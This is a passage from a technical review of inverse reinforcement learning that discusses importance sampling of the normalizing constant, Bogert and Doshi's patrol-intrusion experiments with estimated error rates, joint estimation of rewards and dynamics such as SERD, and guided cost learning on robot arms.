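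This error can also keep the learning from converging. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest value in the sample, so no reward weight can raise the prediction to the demonstrators' 35. Unless the tolerance covers the gap, the weight grows without limit. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) encountered the same kind of divergence with small batches of samples and prevented it by adding the demonstrations to the sampled set.

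Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that under fairly broad conditions an accurate estimate takes about exp(KL) samples, where KL is the divergence of the target distribution from the sampling distribution. In the example, each choice adds about 0.33 to the divergence, so ten choices require fewer than 30 trajectories, 40 choices roughly half a million, and 100 choices more than 100 trillion. If the robot samples from the baseline policy, this divergence is the quantity that Boularias and colleagues minimise. Their solution therefore needs fewer samples than any other distribution that meets the same feature constraints, though it may still need far more than is practical. Trajectory length matters only through the divergence, so steps where the choice of action doesn't affect the reward don't increase the number of samples needed.

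The method divides by the sum of the weights, which reduces the variance but does not solve the problem. Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, prove that reducing the mean squared error of such an estimate by a constant factor can take on the order of 2^H trajectories of length H. They study the related task of using records of an old policy to predict how well a new one would do. If both policies choose among the same fixed routines of at least J steps, the worst-case variance of the ordinary, unnormalized estimate falls from the order of 2^H to 2^(H/J).

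*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) avoids the long product of ratios by weighting visited states instead of whole trajectories. In its example, two policies move an agent around a ring of states, one mostly clockwise and the other mostly anticlockwise with the same probability. Trajectory weights vary exponentially with length, but both policies visit every state equally often, so a single ratio for the current action is enough. The method does not carry over directly to relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, because it assumes that the new policy's action probabilities are known, and those implied by P depend on the unknown transition function.

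The method inherits the trajectory model's optimism about luck, and more samples do not correct it. In the gamble, the estimate converges on 0.79 rather than the causal model's 0.27. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, suspect that this optimism is why relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning did worse than a causal-entropy method in their noisy grid world, although they had to draw the former's samples from an estimated transition model. The 2011 tasks were a mild test of this flaw because a failed action did little harm. A car that could not slow down in time lost a point and its speed, but could carry on.

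### What later methods kept

Muelling, Boularias and colleagues (2014) used model-free inverse reinforcement learning to study strategy in recorded table tennis matches between people. Their features included the distance from the ball to the opponent's elbow. Finn and colleagues cite this feature and the ball-in-a-cup features as examples of the expert knowledge that such rewards required.

Finn and colleagues kept the sampled estimate of Z but replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network. They also replaced the fixed sampling policy with one that they keep training on the current reward. As this policy approaches the fitted distribution, the divergence shrinks and the importance weights become more equal. On a robot arm, their version succeeded at tasks where the 2011 method almost always failed. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *rePIRL* (2026),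 which learns rewards for the reasoning steps of language models, still estimate Z by importance sampling from the current policy. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) instead adjusts how much each trajectory contributes to Z, so that a smaller set can represent the alternatives.

*Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, 2024) drops the trajectory weights and alternates between updating the reward and improving a soft-optimal policy. It assumes a generative model, meaning a simulator that can return a random next state for any state and action on request. Under this assumption, it proves that on the order of 1/ε² samples are enough to recover a reward under which the expert is within ε of optimal. Getting the learned policy within ε of the expert's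 takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples. Neither result guarantees that the recovered reward is the expert's true reward. Few physical robots could meet the assumption, since an operator cannot place a robot in an arbitrary state thousands of times. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) avoids new trials by working from recorded transitions.

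## Patrolling robots whose error probabilities are unknown

Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning needs trials on a robot that moves like the demonstrator's, under a policy the engineer controls. An observer who can only watch other robots cannot run such trials. Bogert and Doshi studied this situation with an intruder robot that watches two patrolling robots from a hiding place, infers their rewards, and tries to reach a goal cell unseen. They introduced the problem in *Multi-Robot Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Occlusion with Interactions*. A year later, in *Multi-Robot Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Occlusion with State Transition Estimation* (Bogert and Doshi, 2015), they dropped the assumption that the intruder knows how often the patrollers' actions fail. *Toward Estimating Others' Transition Models Under Occlusion for Multi-Robot IRL*, also from 2015, and a 2019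 journal article present this work too. Bogert's doctoral thesis, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Applications* (2016), gives the fullest account of these.

### The patrol

The intruder looks out of a doorway and sees only part of the hallway. After watching for a few minutes, it infers a reward for each patroller, computes the policy that each reward implies, predicts where the patrollers will be, and plans a route and a starting time. A patroller spots the intruder if the patroller is within about six cells and facing it.

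On the smaller of Bogert's two maps, a patroller occupies one of 31 cells and faces one of four directions. Every two seconds it drives forward, turns left, turns right or stops. Its true reward is 1 for driving forward, 0.5 for turning in one short stretch of the hallway and −1 for turning in the others.

The intruder needs the patrollers' error rates both to infer their reward, which requires averages over next states, and to time its own movements. A patroller whose forward moves succeed 90% of the time covers an average of 27 cells in 30 attempts, while one that succeeds 72% of the time covers fewer than 22. The difference of more than five cells is almost as far as a patroller can see, so an intruder that has the right reward but the wrong error rate could still walk into view.

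The patrollers also interfere with each other when they meet in a narrow corridor. The intruder models each meeting as a game and considers its Nash equilibria, which are pairs of actions where neither robot would gain by changing only its own action. It gives more weight to the equilibria that better reproduce the movements it saw.

### A known intention and an unknown error rate

Bogert and Doshi assume that every action in every state has one intended next state and that the intruder knows that state. For example, driving forward should move the robot one cell ahead. The intruder does not know how often an action succeeds, and it needs an error model for where the robot ends up when the action fails.

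Bogert compared four models of what happens when an action fails: the robot stays where it is, ends up where a different action would have taken it, moves to a cell within a metre, or moves anywhere on the map. The first model fitted best in every run, because robots usually failed by moving too slowly to reach the next cell in time. Bogert's formula adds the probabilities of the observed failures instead of multiplying them, as in a likelihood. If they had been multiplied, a single failure that ended in a neighbouring cell would have ruled out the first model.

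One success probability per state and action is still too many to estimate, since the intruder never sees most of the combinations. Bogert and Doshi therefore assume that an action succeeds only if every component it uses works, and that components fail independently:

T(intended state | s,a) ≈ product of Pr(c works) over the components c that the action uses.

The 2015 abstract describes four components. Every action except turning left uses the left wheel, and every action except turning right uses the right wheel. Every action except stopping uses the navigation system, and all actions depend on the floor not being slippery. The robot uses the same wheels in the hidden part of the hallway, so its observed failures provide information about its unobserved moves.

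Suppose the intruder sees a patroller drive forward successfully 72% of the time and turn left successfully 90% of the time, but never sees it turn right. Writing L, R, N and F for the success probabilities of the left wheel, right wheel, navigation and floor,

L·R·N·F = 0.72

R·N·F = 0.90.

Dividing the first equation by the second gives L = 0.8. A right turn succeeds with probability L·N·F = 0.8·N·F. Since R·N·F is 0.90 and no probability exceeds 1, N·F lies between 0.9 and 1, so the right turn must succeed between 72% and 80% of the time.

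To choose a value in that range, Bogert and Doshi maximise the total entropy of the components,

−Σ [p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)],

where p is each component's success probability. This quantity is largest when every p is one half, so the rule makes each component as unpredictable as the observations allow. In the example it divides the failures equally among R, N and F, giving each a value of about 0.965. The right turn then succeeds 0.8 × 0.965² of the time, or about 75%.

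The estimate depends on how the engineer lists the components. If "floor" becomes two components, one for grip and one for bumps, the estimate for the right turn falls from 74.6% to 73.9%, although the robot has not changed. The choice hardly matters when the observations already confine the estimate to a range of eight percentage points, but it matters a lot for a component that no visible action uses, because maximum entropy gives that component a success probability of one half. Bogert suggests setting this probability to 1 instead, which yields only an upper bound on the success probabilities of the actions that use the component.

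If the intruder sees all four actions often enough, it doesn't need to maximize entropy. It has four equations for four unknowns and can find every component by simple division.

### A separate use of entropy for the reward

The entropy above describes mechanical failures, not the patrollers' preferences. The intruder first estimates the transition function and then, holding it fixed, infers the rewards by solving a second maximum-entropy problem. Errors in the transition function therefore carry over into the inferred rewards, whereas methods that estimate both together can use the expert's choices as evidence about the dynamics.

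To learn the reward, Bogert and Doshi use a probability distribution over whole policies rather than over trajectories or single actions. They choose the highest-entropy distribution whose feature expectations match the patrollers' in the visible states. When all states are visible, a policy's probability is proportional to the exponential of its expected reward. This model averages over random outcomes before taking the exponential, so, like the causal model, it avoids the trajectory model's tendency to overestimate the probability of lucky outcomes.

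The implementation is cruder because the intruder has only a few minutes to compute. It keeps only the best policy for each candidate reward and scores the reward by how much value the observed actions lose compared with that policy's actions.

### Simulated patrols and a damaged wheel

In the 2015 experiments, Bogert and Doshi varied the visible share of the map from 10% to 100% and the observation time from about 50 to 400 seconds, averaging 200 simulated runs for each combination. They measured how often the learned policy chose the patroller's actual action across all states. This agreement improved with both visibility and observation time. The intruder's success rate rose as agreement improved, reaching 60% at best.

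These measures test predictions of behaviour. The designers scored actions and successful intrusions, although they had written the true reward weights and could have compared the learned weights with those instead. The intruder also faces the same patrollers it watched, with the same wheels, so a reward that only reproduces their policy would work well. The reward features also helped, since Bogert chose them to limit the search to plausible patrols.

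In the thesis, Bogert slowed the left wheel of one patroller with a small program that multiplied the wheel's commanded speed by a fraction. The patroller's navigation system had no information about this and kept slowing down to correct its path. In simulation, intruders that learned the error rates succeeded more often than otherwise identical ones that assumed a fixed rate for both patrollers, because no single rate could fit both the damaged robot and the undamaged one.

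Another baseline fitted a general transition model, without shared components, to the recording. It found no usable plan in 100% of runs with hidden areas and 90% of runs without them, while the other methods ran out of time in under 4% of runs. The learned-model baseline of Boularias and colleagues had failed on their grid for a similar reason.

On average, the component estimates located the damage correctly. The estimated success probability was clearly lower for the damaged patroller's left wheel than for its right wheel, a statistically significant difference. When both patrollers were undamaged, the estimates for the two wheels were about the same.

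This result is hard to reconcile with the thesis's list of components, which assigns both wheels to every action except stopping. The two wheels then always appear together in the equations, so swapping their values changes nothing and no amount of data could show which one is damaged. Bogert probably used the 2015 list instead, because it distinguishes the wheels and gives each action a different set of components, which fits the thesis's statement that the experiment had four constraints, one per action. The 2015 list suits a robot that turns left by pivoting on a stationary left wheel, but not one that spins on the spot by driving its wheels in opposite directions.

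Bogert also ran the task with physical Turtlebots, which are small two-wheeled research robots. The intruder could see very little of the patrol. Each method had ten attempts in each condition:

| Intruder's method | Successes with one damaged wheel | Successes with no damage |
|---|---|---|
| Learned error rates | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Success probability fixed at 0.9 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Random starting time | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

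Learning the error rates produced one more success in each column, which could easily be luck. Reliably detecting a true difference between 50% and 60% would take nearly 400 runs per method. The physical trials show that the whole system can work on real robots, but the evidence that learning the error rates helps comes from the simulations.

### Where the component model can fail

Assuming that components fail independently is less restrictive than it looks if the list of components includes the common cause. Suppose a wet floor makes both wheels slip together 20% of the time and nothing else goes wrong. Forward moves and turns then all succeed 80% of the time, and dividing these rates correctly gives each wheel a success probability of 1 and attributes the failures to a component the actions share. Without a floor or navigation component, the same turns would give each wheel a probability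 of 0.8, and the model would predict that an unseen forward move succeeds only 64% of the time.

It is harder to represent components that compensate for one another. Multiplying by another probability can never raise a product, so in this model driving forward cannot be more reliable than turning left. A navigation system that corrects straight driving better than turning would violate this constraint.

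Small samples can violate it as well. A patroller turns much less often than it drives forward, so the intruder may have to estimate the turning rates from a few observations. In the worked example, 18 successful left turns out of 20 imply a left-wheel value of 0.8. Sixteen successes would have implied 0.9, and 20 would have implied 0.72. Fourteen would have implied a value above 1, so no set of probabilities could satisfy the equations exactly. Bogert's solver penalises violations instead of forbidding them, so it would return probabilities that satisfy the equations only approximately. Averaging over many runs can reveal a damaged wheel that would not show up in a single run.

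The model also assumes that components work as well in hidden places as in visible ones. One floor value covers the whole map, so the estimate would not reflect a puddle beyond the intruder's view. The engineer could give the hidden corridor its own floor component, but there would then be no observations from which to estimate its value.

A more basic difficulty is that the intruder needs to know the intended outcomes but sees only the patrollers' positions, not their commands. In the thesis, the intruder infers the most likely action from two successive states. Applied literally, this rule would count a forward command that left the robot in its cell as a successful stop, and the failure would go uncounted. Telling a failed move from a deliberate stop requires extra knowledge, such as the fact that patrollers rarely stop in mid-corridor.

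Bogert acknowledges that assuming one intended outcome per action is a limitation, and suggests allowing several or learning the intended outcomes from data. The assumption suits a robot moving between cells better than one pushing a box, because a pushed box may ordinarily slide or tip in several ways.

Some of the apparent randomness in the patrol came from the robot moving slowly. A robot that travels 72% of a cell per step misses 28% of its targets, but at fairly regular intervals. A model that treats the misses as independent random events gets the average speed right, but it gives the robot's position after 30 steps a standard deviation of about 2.5 cells, when the position may be almost fully predictable. An intruder using this model would be too cautious about when the corridor is clear.

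### Hidden and misread observations

The 2015 method matches features only where the intruder can see, so it discards evidence about what happens out of sight. For example, if a patroller disappears round a corner and returns 20 seconds later facing the other way, it must have turned while hidden. The thesis also develops an expectation-maximization method, which alternates between using the current reward to calculate how probable each possible hidden path is and refitting the reward to the completed trajectories.

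Bogert tested this method on a robot arm that learned to sort balls from recordings of a person. The recordings hid whether the person had gripped each ball firmly or gently, but the time taken gave a clue. Using the reward from this method, the arm sorted 23 of 24 balls correctly, dropped one and damaged none, the same result as when the learner was told the true grips. Matching only visible features led to five damaged balls, and deleting the hidden portions led to 11.

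The methods scored equally but learned different rewards. For gentle handling of one type of soft ball, the new method learned a weight of 0.011, while the learner with the true grips learned 0.499. In the robot's model, a firm grip succeeds 89% of the time and a gentle one 83%. If the reward for gentleness does not depend on keeping hold of the ball, the smaller weight favours the gentle grip by only about 0.001. If gentle grips succeeded 82% of the time instead, the arm would switch to the firm grip and crush the ball.

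Filling gaps also requires a transition function, because the probability of a hidden path depends on how actions turn out. For the ball task, Bogert built the timing part of that function using the true grips, so the learner indirectly benefited from information the recordings hid. For the patrol, Bogert fixed the success probability at 92.5%. The number of possible hidden paths grows exponentially with the time a robot is out of sight. Bogert and Doshi addressed this problem for several robots in *Scaling Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Multiple Robots under Occlusion*. In the thesis's patrol tests, the best approach repeatedly redrew one robot's state and action at a single time step while holding the rest of the path fixed.

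Speed matters because the intruder needs time to act on what it learns. In *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2018) updated the reward after each new trajectory instead of refitting everything. On the simulated patrol, this was up to four times as fast as refitting and about as accurate. It succeeded in about 65% of runs with full visibility, while refitting never exceeded 40%, in part because it often ran out of time. They assumed the dynamics were known and left unknown dynamics to future work. A later version, *I2RL* (2021), added physical robots and again found an advantage over refitting.

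Sensor error, a separate problem from hidden areas, can be mistaken for transition noise. If the intruder places a patroller in the wrong cell 5% of the time, a forward move that succeeds 90% of the time will appear to succeed only about 81% of the time, because the intruder must locate the patroller correctly both before and after the move. The physical intruder located patrollers by coloured patches and could not see which way they faced, so it assumed that they faced the way they were moving.

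*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (2017) adds an observation model to the patrol problem, for an intruder that usually hears a patroller instead of seeing it. Suresh and Doshi (2022), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL Under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, look for the most probable reward after summing over the hidden parts of the trajectory. In a produce-sorting task with a physical robot, their method outperformed an earlier method for hidden data. *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Learned Observation Model* covers the case where the sensor's error rates are also unknown. It applies maximum entropy to features of the perception process, much as the 2015 method applied it to wheels and floors. One of its tests is a patrol by two Turtlebots.

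More data does not necessarily remove the estimation error caused by sensor noise. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (2026) points out that a standard way of fitting costs to noisy recordings is inconsistent, meaning that its estimates may not approach the true cost even as the number of demonstrations grows.

A recording can also lack something that the expert saw. A patroller may stop for a person outside the intruder's view, and the intruder may then attribute the stop to a faulty wheel or a preference for stopping. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions appear optimal. Their work is motivated by healthcare, where a clinician's decision may look poor only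 because the record omits what the clinician knew.

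## Estimating the reward and the transition function together

Bogert and Doshi estimated error rates before rewards. Joint methods fit the dynamics and the reward at the same time, using the expert's choices as evidence about both. However, an error in one estimate can cancel an error in the other.

Suppose an action reaches a goal with probability p and gives a reward of r if it does, while missing the goal or choosing the alternative gives 0. A soft-optimal expert's log-odds of choosing the action equal its expected reward, p times r. If the expert chooses it about 83% of the time, the log-odds are 1.6, which fits a reward of 2 if the action works 80% of the time, 1.6 if it always works, and 4 if it works 40% of the time. Observing more choices of this kind makes the estimate of the product more precise but does not separate p from r.

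Observed outcomes can help separate the success probability p from the reward r. If 66 of 83 attempts succeed, p is about 0.8 and r is about 2. Sampling error in p alone still leaves r between about 1.8 and 2.3.

The problem gets worse as the number of states grows. Rawat and Rust compare the number of unknowns with the number of probabilities in a policy. With 400 states and 5 actions, a policy provides 1,600 independent numbers, while an unrestricted transition function has about 800,000. A joint method therefore needs restrictions, such as the assumption that all forest cells have the same dynamics.

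### The joint likelihood

Herman and colleagues call their 2016 method simultaneous estimation of rewards and dynamics (SERD). It has three sets of parameters: the reward weights, the transition function Tₑ that the expert believed in, and the true transition function T. The method maximises the log-likelihood of the recorded actions and next states together:

L = Σ [log π(a|s) + log T(s′|s,a)].

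The sum runs over every step of every demonstration, and π is the soft-optimal policy for the reward and Tₑ. If the engineer assumes that the expert knew the true dynamics, Tₑ and T share the same parameters, and these must fit both the expert's choices and their outcomes.

Economists have used the same likelihood since the 1980s. Rawat and Rust describe the nested fixed-point algorithm, which searches over parameters in an outer loop and solves the soft Bellman equations again for each candidate. Economists with enough data often estimate the transition function first and then treat it as known.

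SERD climbs the likelihood by gradient steps. For any parameter θ, the effect on the log probability of an action is

∂log π(a|s)/∂θ = ∂Q(s,a)/∂θ − Σ π(a′|s) ∂Q(s,a′)/∂θ.

A change therefore makes a recorded action more likely if it raises that action's value by more than the average. Differentiating the soft Bellman equations gives the effect on the value itself:

∂Q(s,a)/∂θ = ∂r(s,a)/∂θ + γ Σ V(s′) ∂Tₑ(s′|s,a)/∂θ + γ Σ Tₑ(s′|s,a) π(a′|s′) ∂Q(s′,a′)/∂θ.

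A reward weight affects the derivative directly through ∂r. A parameter of the believed dynamics affects it through the sum containing V, because it changes the chance of reaching valuable states. The last sum adds the effects on later steps to the derivative at the current step.

The algorithm starts with random reward weights and a transition function estimated from the recorded outcomes, smoothed so that unseen outcomes have nonzero probability. It then repeatedly solves for Q and V, computes the policy, solves the gradient equation, and adjusts all the parameters.

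Herman and colleagues prove that repeated substitution solves both the soft Bellman equations and the gradient equation. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.99 a thousandfold reduction takes at most about 700 passes. The proof does not cover the outer gradient ascent, which can stop at a local maximum. Herman's doctoral thesis on the method, *Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics in Inverse Reinforcement Learning Problems* (2020), suggests running the ascent from several random starting points.

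With n states, k actions and N parameters, solving the gradient equation directly takes on the order of N(nk)³ operations, and one pass of the iterative version takes on the order of N(nk)². Doubling a grid's resolution in both directions multiplies these operation counts by 64 and 16, respectively. The method also needs a finite list of states, and an arm with six joints and ten positions per joint has a million states.

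### What choices reveal about unseen transitions

Suppose reaching a goal gives a reward of 10 and an open path reaches it 80% of the time, so the open path has a value of 8. A forest path leads to the same goal, but the expert takes the open path on all 100 recorded visits. A soft-optimal expert who behaves like this probably takes the forest path less than 3% of the time. The forest path's value must then be at least 3.5 lower than the open path's, so the learner can infer that its success probability is below about 0.45, even though the data include no steps in the forest.

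However, the bound depends on the reward. If the expert also assigns a penalty of 4 to walking among trees, the forest path could succeed up to 85% of the time.

In Herman's smallest example, the expert's choices don't even show which state it wants to be in. From state 1, action a leads to state 2 two-thirds of the time and otherwise leaves the agent in state 1. The expert always picks a over the alternative, b, and cannot leave state 2 after reaching it. It may want to reach state 2 and avoid b because b leads there less often, or it may want to stay in state 1 and avoid b because b leads to state 2 even more often than a does. In an informal survey, most people assumed that the expert wanted to be in state 2.

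Herman generated 5,000 sets of demonstrations and applied SERD and causal-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to them. The causal-entropy method used a separately estimated transition function, which gave b a 50% chance of reaching state 2 because there were no data on b. With that value fixed, the method found only the explanation in which the expert wants state 2. SERD found either that explanation or the other one, depending on its random starting point.

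SERD's advantage here is that repeated runs reveal the ambiguity, but a single run still returns one answer, which may be wrong. The evidence cannot show which explanation is right, although Herman suggests that the likelihood might, since the explanation favouring state 1 scored lower. It probably scored lower because action a leaves the agent in state 1 only a third of the time. That limits how much worse action b can be, so this explanation needs a larger reward to make the expert equally consistent, and the fitting procedure penalised large weights.

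### Two satellite maps

The main test of SERD was a navigation task on a satellite image divided into 20 by 20 cells. The agent could move in four directions or stay put. On open ground, a move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise took the agent to the left or right of the intended direction. In forest, it succeeded with probability 0.3, and each of the other four outcomes (including not moving) had probability 0.175. Advancing one cell therefore took an average of 8 moves in forest and 1.25 on open ground, so a long detour around the trees could be faster.

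The true reward had two features, the brightness of the image and an indicator for the goal, each with a weight of 6. Roads were bright, so the expert preferred them. The learner knew these features and which cells were forest, but not the weights or the transition probabilities. It estimated a separate set of five outcome probabilities for each direction on each terrain, plus one set for staying, for a total of 45 transition parameters. Herman and colleagues made the problem harder by not assuming that all four directions behave alike.

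The experiments compared SERD with two methods that kept the initial transition estimate fixed: causal-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning. SERD gave the highest likelihood to new demonstrations from the true model, and its advantage was statistically significant with more than three training demonstrations. Its transition function and policy were also closer to the true ones. SERD helped most when demonstrations were scarce, as one would expect, because counting outcomes is sufficient when there is enough data.

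Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning did worse than the causal-entropy method. Herman and colleagues suspect that this is because its trajectory model is too optimistic about chance outcomes, and the numbers make that plausible. The model penalizes a successful forest step by only log(1/0.3) = 1.2 relative to a certain one. But the expert actually loses about seven extra moves per cell, and each move of delay postpones a reward of 6 per step at the goal.

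Still, the test does not isolate the cause. Herman and colleagues had only expert demonstrations, so they generated the method's extra trajectories from the estimated transition function and an estimated policy. Errors in either estimate could have affected the result, and importance sampling may have added further error.

In the second part of the test, they applied the learned reward and transition function to a different satellite image, where the agent had to cross areas unlike those in the demonstrations. SERD again predicted the true expert best, and its advantage was significant when it had learned from more than 12 demonstrations.

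Both maps had the same two kinds of terrain, and SERD reused its transition estimates from the first map on the second. Errors in the reward and transition estimates that cancelled on the first map could therefore cancel on the second. In the one-step example, a learner that wrongly estimates r = 4 and p = 0.4 will still predict the expert's choice correctly wherever the same action leads to the same goal. SERD's more accurate transition estimates make large errors of this kind less likely, but Herman and colleagues weighted the accuracy measure by how often the true expert visited each state, so errors about rarely entered forest counted for little. They knew the true reward weights but did not report how close the learned weights were to them.

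The test used no physical robot. Herman and colleagues generated the expert's actions from the same soft-optimal model that SERD assumes, and they set the believed and true dynamics equal. These conditions favour SERD, but they favour the causal-entropy baseline equally, except that the baseline keeps its transition estimate fixed.

Estimating the reward and the dynamics together can distort the dynamics to improve the fit, as happened with one variant in the thesis. This variant assumes an expert who computes the values of optimal behaviour and then chooses among actions with some randomness. Without priors, it predicted the expert better than the other methods on the first map but poorly on the second. Herman found that it had distorted the transition probabilities in the forest, where there were few data, to match the expert's actions more closely. Priors favouring small reward weights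 and spread-out transition probabilities largely solved the problem.

### If the expert's beliefs differ from the true dynamics

Suppose the expert in the one-step example values the goal at 4 but believes the action works only 40% of the time, when it works 80% of the time. The log-odds are still 1.6. A learner that assumes the expert's believed dynamics are the true ones uses the 80% success rate and infers a reward of 2, half the true value.

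If other choices have already fixed the goal's reward at 4, the expert's mistake biases the estimated dynamics instead. Suppose the data contain 100 choices, 83 attempts and 66 successes. The outcomes alone give an estimate of about 0.80, in line with the true probability of 0.8, but the choices suggest the expert's belief, p = 0.4. The joint likelihood is highest between the two, at about p = 0.68.

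An engineer can avoid this compromise by giving Tₑ and T separate parameters, as SERD allows. The outcomes then determine T, but only the choices provide evidence about Tₑ, so reward and noise are again hard to tell apart. Herman proposes a prior that penalises differences between the two transition functions, but leaves the case of separate parameters to future work. Another option is to collect demonstrations of tasks with known rewards. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) uses such tasks to fit a person's believed dynamics and then infers the person's rewards in new tasks.

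### Human demonstrations in a simulated hallway

Herman later tested SERD on demonstrations from people, who need not follow the soft-optimal model. The demonstrators steered a simulated robot through a crowded hallway to a goal in a side corridor. The simulated pedestrians kept to the right. The demonstrators kept the robot in the stream of pedestrians until it reached the intersection, rather than taking the shortest diagonal route.

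The learner received up to 20 demonstrations. It had separate transition probabilities for moving with the crowd, against it, across it, and for standing still. Its reward features were reaching the goal, keeping to the right, and staying close to walls.

SERD predicted held-out human actions better than the other methods, including when the robot started from another part of the hallway. Its transition function was also more accurate than the initial estimate when both were compared with one fitted to a larger set of recordings.

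Herman varied how far SERD could move its transition function from the initial estimate. Over the range tested, keeping it closer always made the transition function more accurate. With more demonstrations, however, letting it move further improved the predictions of human actions. Herman suggests that the demonstrators were not acting as the soft-optimal model assumes. If so, SERD was partly using the transition function to compensate for errors in its model of the demonstrators, much as the variant on the satellite map had done.

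Herman then ran each learned policy on the simulated robot. The robot took about as long to reach the goal with each method, and slightly less with SERD, but with some of the learned policies it failed to get there within seven minutes. SERD's predicted arrival times closely matched the actual times, while the other methods' predictions were far off. Herman concludes that the causal-entropy method had also learned the reward well, and that SERD is most useful when an engineer needs a good transition function, for example to predict how long a delivery will take.

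### Later joint methods

In large or continuous state spaces, solving the soft Bellman equations at every step is often too slow. Rawat and Rust describe a 2024 estimator by Luo and Sang that represents Q with a flexible function, such as a neural network. It maximises the joint likelihood minus a penalty for violating the soft Bellman equations, so it can adjust the Q-values and the other parameters together.

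*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also extends joint estimation beyond small tables of states. Its analysis shows that, without a prior, the gradient from the expert's choices both raises the reward for what the expert does and changes the believed dynamics so that the expert's actions lead to more valuable states. As a result, a learner cannot distinguish a high reward from falsely optimistic dynamics.

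This can happen in the one-step example when the learner starts with a reward of 1 and a success probability of 0.5 and follows the gradient of the choice likelihood alone. The probability rises faster than the reward at first and reaches 1 before the log-odds reach 1.6. The reward then rises to 1.6 and stops. The result fits the choices perfectly, but the estimated success probability of 1 implies that the action never fails.

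In *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, Benac, Sharma and colleagues (2024) avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the reward is known. Their baseline is a version of SERD with a fixed reward, and they criticise its gradient search as slow and prone to getting stuck at local peaks. Their own method requires that all the actions the expert took in a state have values within ε of each other, and that every other action is at least ε worse. They can use quadratic programming to find a single transition function that satisfies these constraints. They also sample many that do, which shows how much the demonstrations leave uncertain.

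The tests included grid worlds and hospital records of patients with low blood pressure, and the method generally led to better decisions than the baselines. It could also predict which new reward functions the learned dynamics would be good enough for.

Hard constraints are also risky when data are scarce, because the learner treats any action missing from a state's records as a bad one. An expert who takes an acceptable action 12% of the time has about a 28% chance of never taking it in 10 visits to the state. The constraints would then force the learner to estimate dynamics that make that action worse.

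Benac and colleagues acknowledge that rewards are often hard to specify in robotics, and they add a version of their method that also learns the reward. They report that it performs about as well as the version given the true reward, although this does not show that the learned reward is correct.

A different form of joint learning has since been used on physical robots. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) taught robot arms to push blocks, pick and place objects, and put a mug on a plate. The demonstrations contained observations, such as camera images, but not the actions that produced them. Each arm also practised on its own and learned a transition function and a reward at the same time.

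The transition function predicts a compressed description of the next observation and learns only from the arm's own attempts. Its training objective does not contain the reward, so fitting the reward to the demonstrations cannot directly make its predictions falsely optimistic. The reward is trained separately to score transitions in the demonstrations above those from the arm's practice. However, the method requires practice trials, which SERD was designed to avoid.

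In physical tests, the best saved version of the pick-and-place controller succeeded 82% of the time after less than 40 minutes of training, and the final version succeeded 68% of the time. An otherwise similar method without the learned transition function or planning never succeeded. An imitation method with access to the demonstrator's actions succeeded 12% of the time.

Han and colleagues measured task success, not whether the learned reward matched the demonstrator's. Their transition function predicts a single outcome instead of giving a probability for each possible one. Training minimises squared error, so its predictions tend towards the average outcome. If a grasp fails one time in five, that average lies between holding the block and dropping it, and may not match either result.

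## Guided cost learning on a robot arm

SERD solves the soft Bellman equations over a list of states, which is impractical for a seven-jointed arm handling plates or cups. Guided cost learning, which Finn and colleagues introduced in 2016, does not need such a list. The robot practises the task while it learns, using the same trials to estimate a cost function and improve a policy. A cost is a negative reward, so the learner looks for a function that is low along the demonstrations.

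### The normalizing constant

The method fits the trajectory model, which in terms of cost is

p(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z.

Z is the sum of exp(−c(τ)) over every trajectory the robot could produce (an integral if states are continuous). It appears in the loss, which is the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations:

L = average cost of the demonstrations + log Z.

The log Z term prevents the learner from reducing the loss indefinitely by lowering the cost of every trajectory. Subtracting 1 from every trajectory's cost lowers the first term by 1 but raises log Z by 1, so the loss stays the same. The learner can reduce the loss only by lowering the cost of the demonstrations relative to other trajectories.

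The dynamics determine which alternative trajectories are possible, and only those count towards Z. When pouring almonds into a cup, for example, a trajectory in which the almonds leap across by themselves might have a very low cost, but it must be excluded because it cannot happen. When transitions are noisy, Z also depends on how often each outcome occurs, so *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes the transition probabilities in the integral. Even with a perfect transition function, computing Z exactly is practical only in small, discrete problems, whereas one of the tasks below has a 32-dimensional state and trials of 100 time steps.

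Finn and colleagues therefore estimate Z by importance sampling, as in relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning. If a policy produces M trajectories and q(τ) is the probability of each, then

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ w(τ), where w(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / q(τ).

The gradient of the loss with respect to the cost's parameters θ is

∂L/∂θ = average of ∂c/∂θ over the demonstrations − Σ w(τ) ∂c/∂θ / Σ w(τ).

Each step down this gradient makes the demonstrations cheaper and the sampled trajectories more expensive, especially those that the current cost rates as good.

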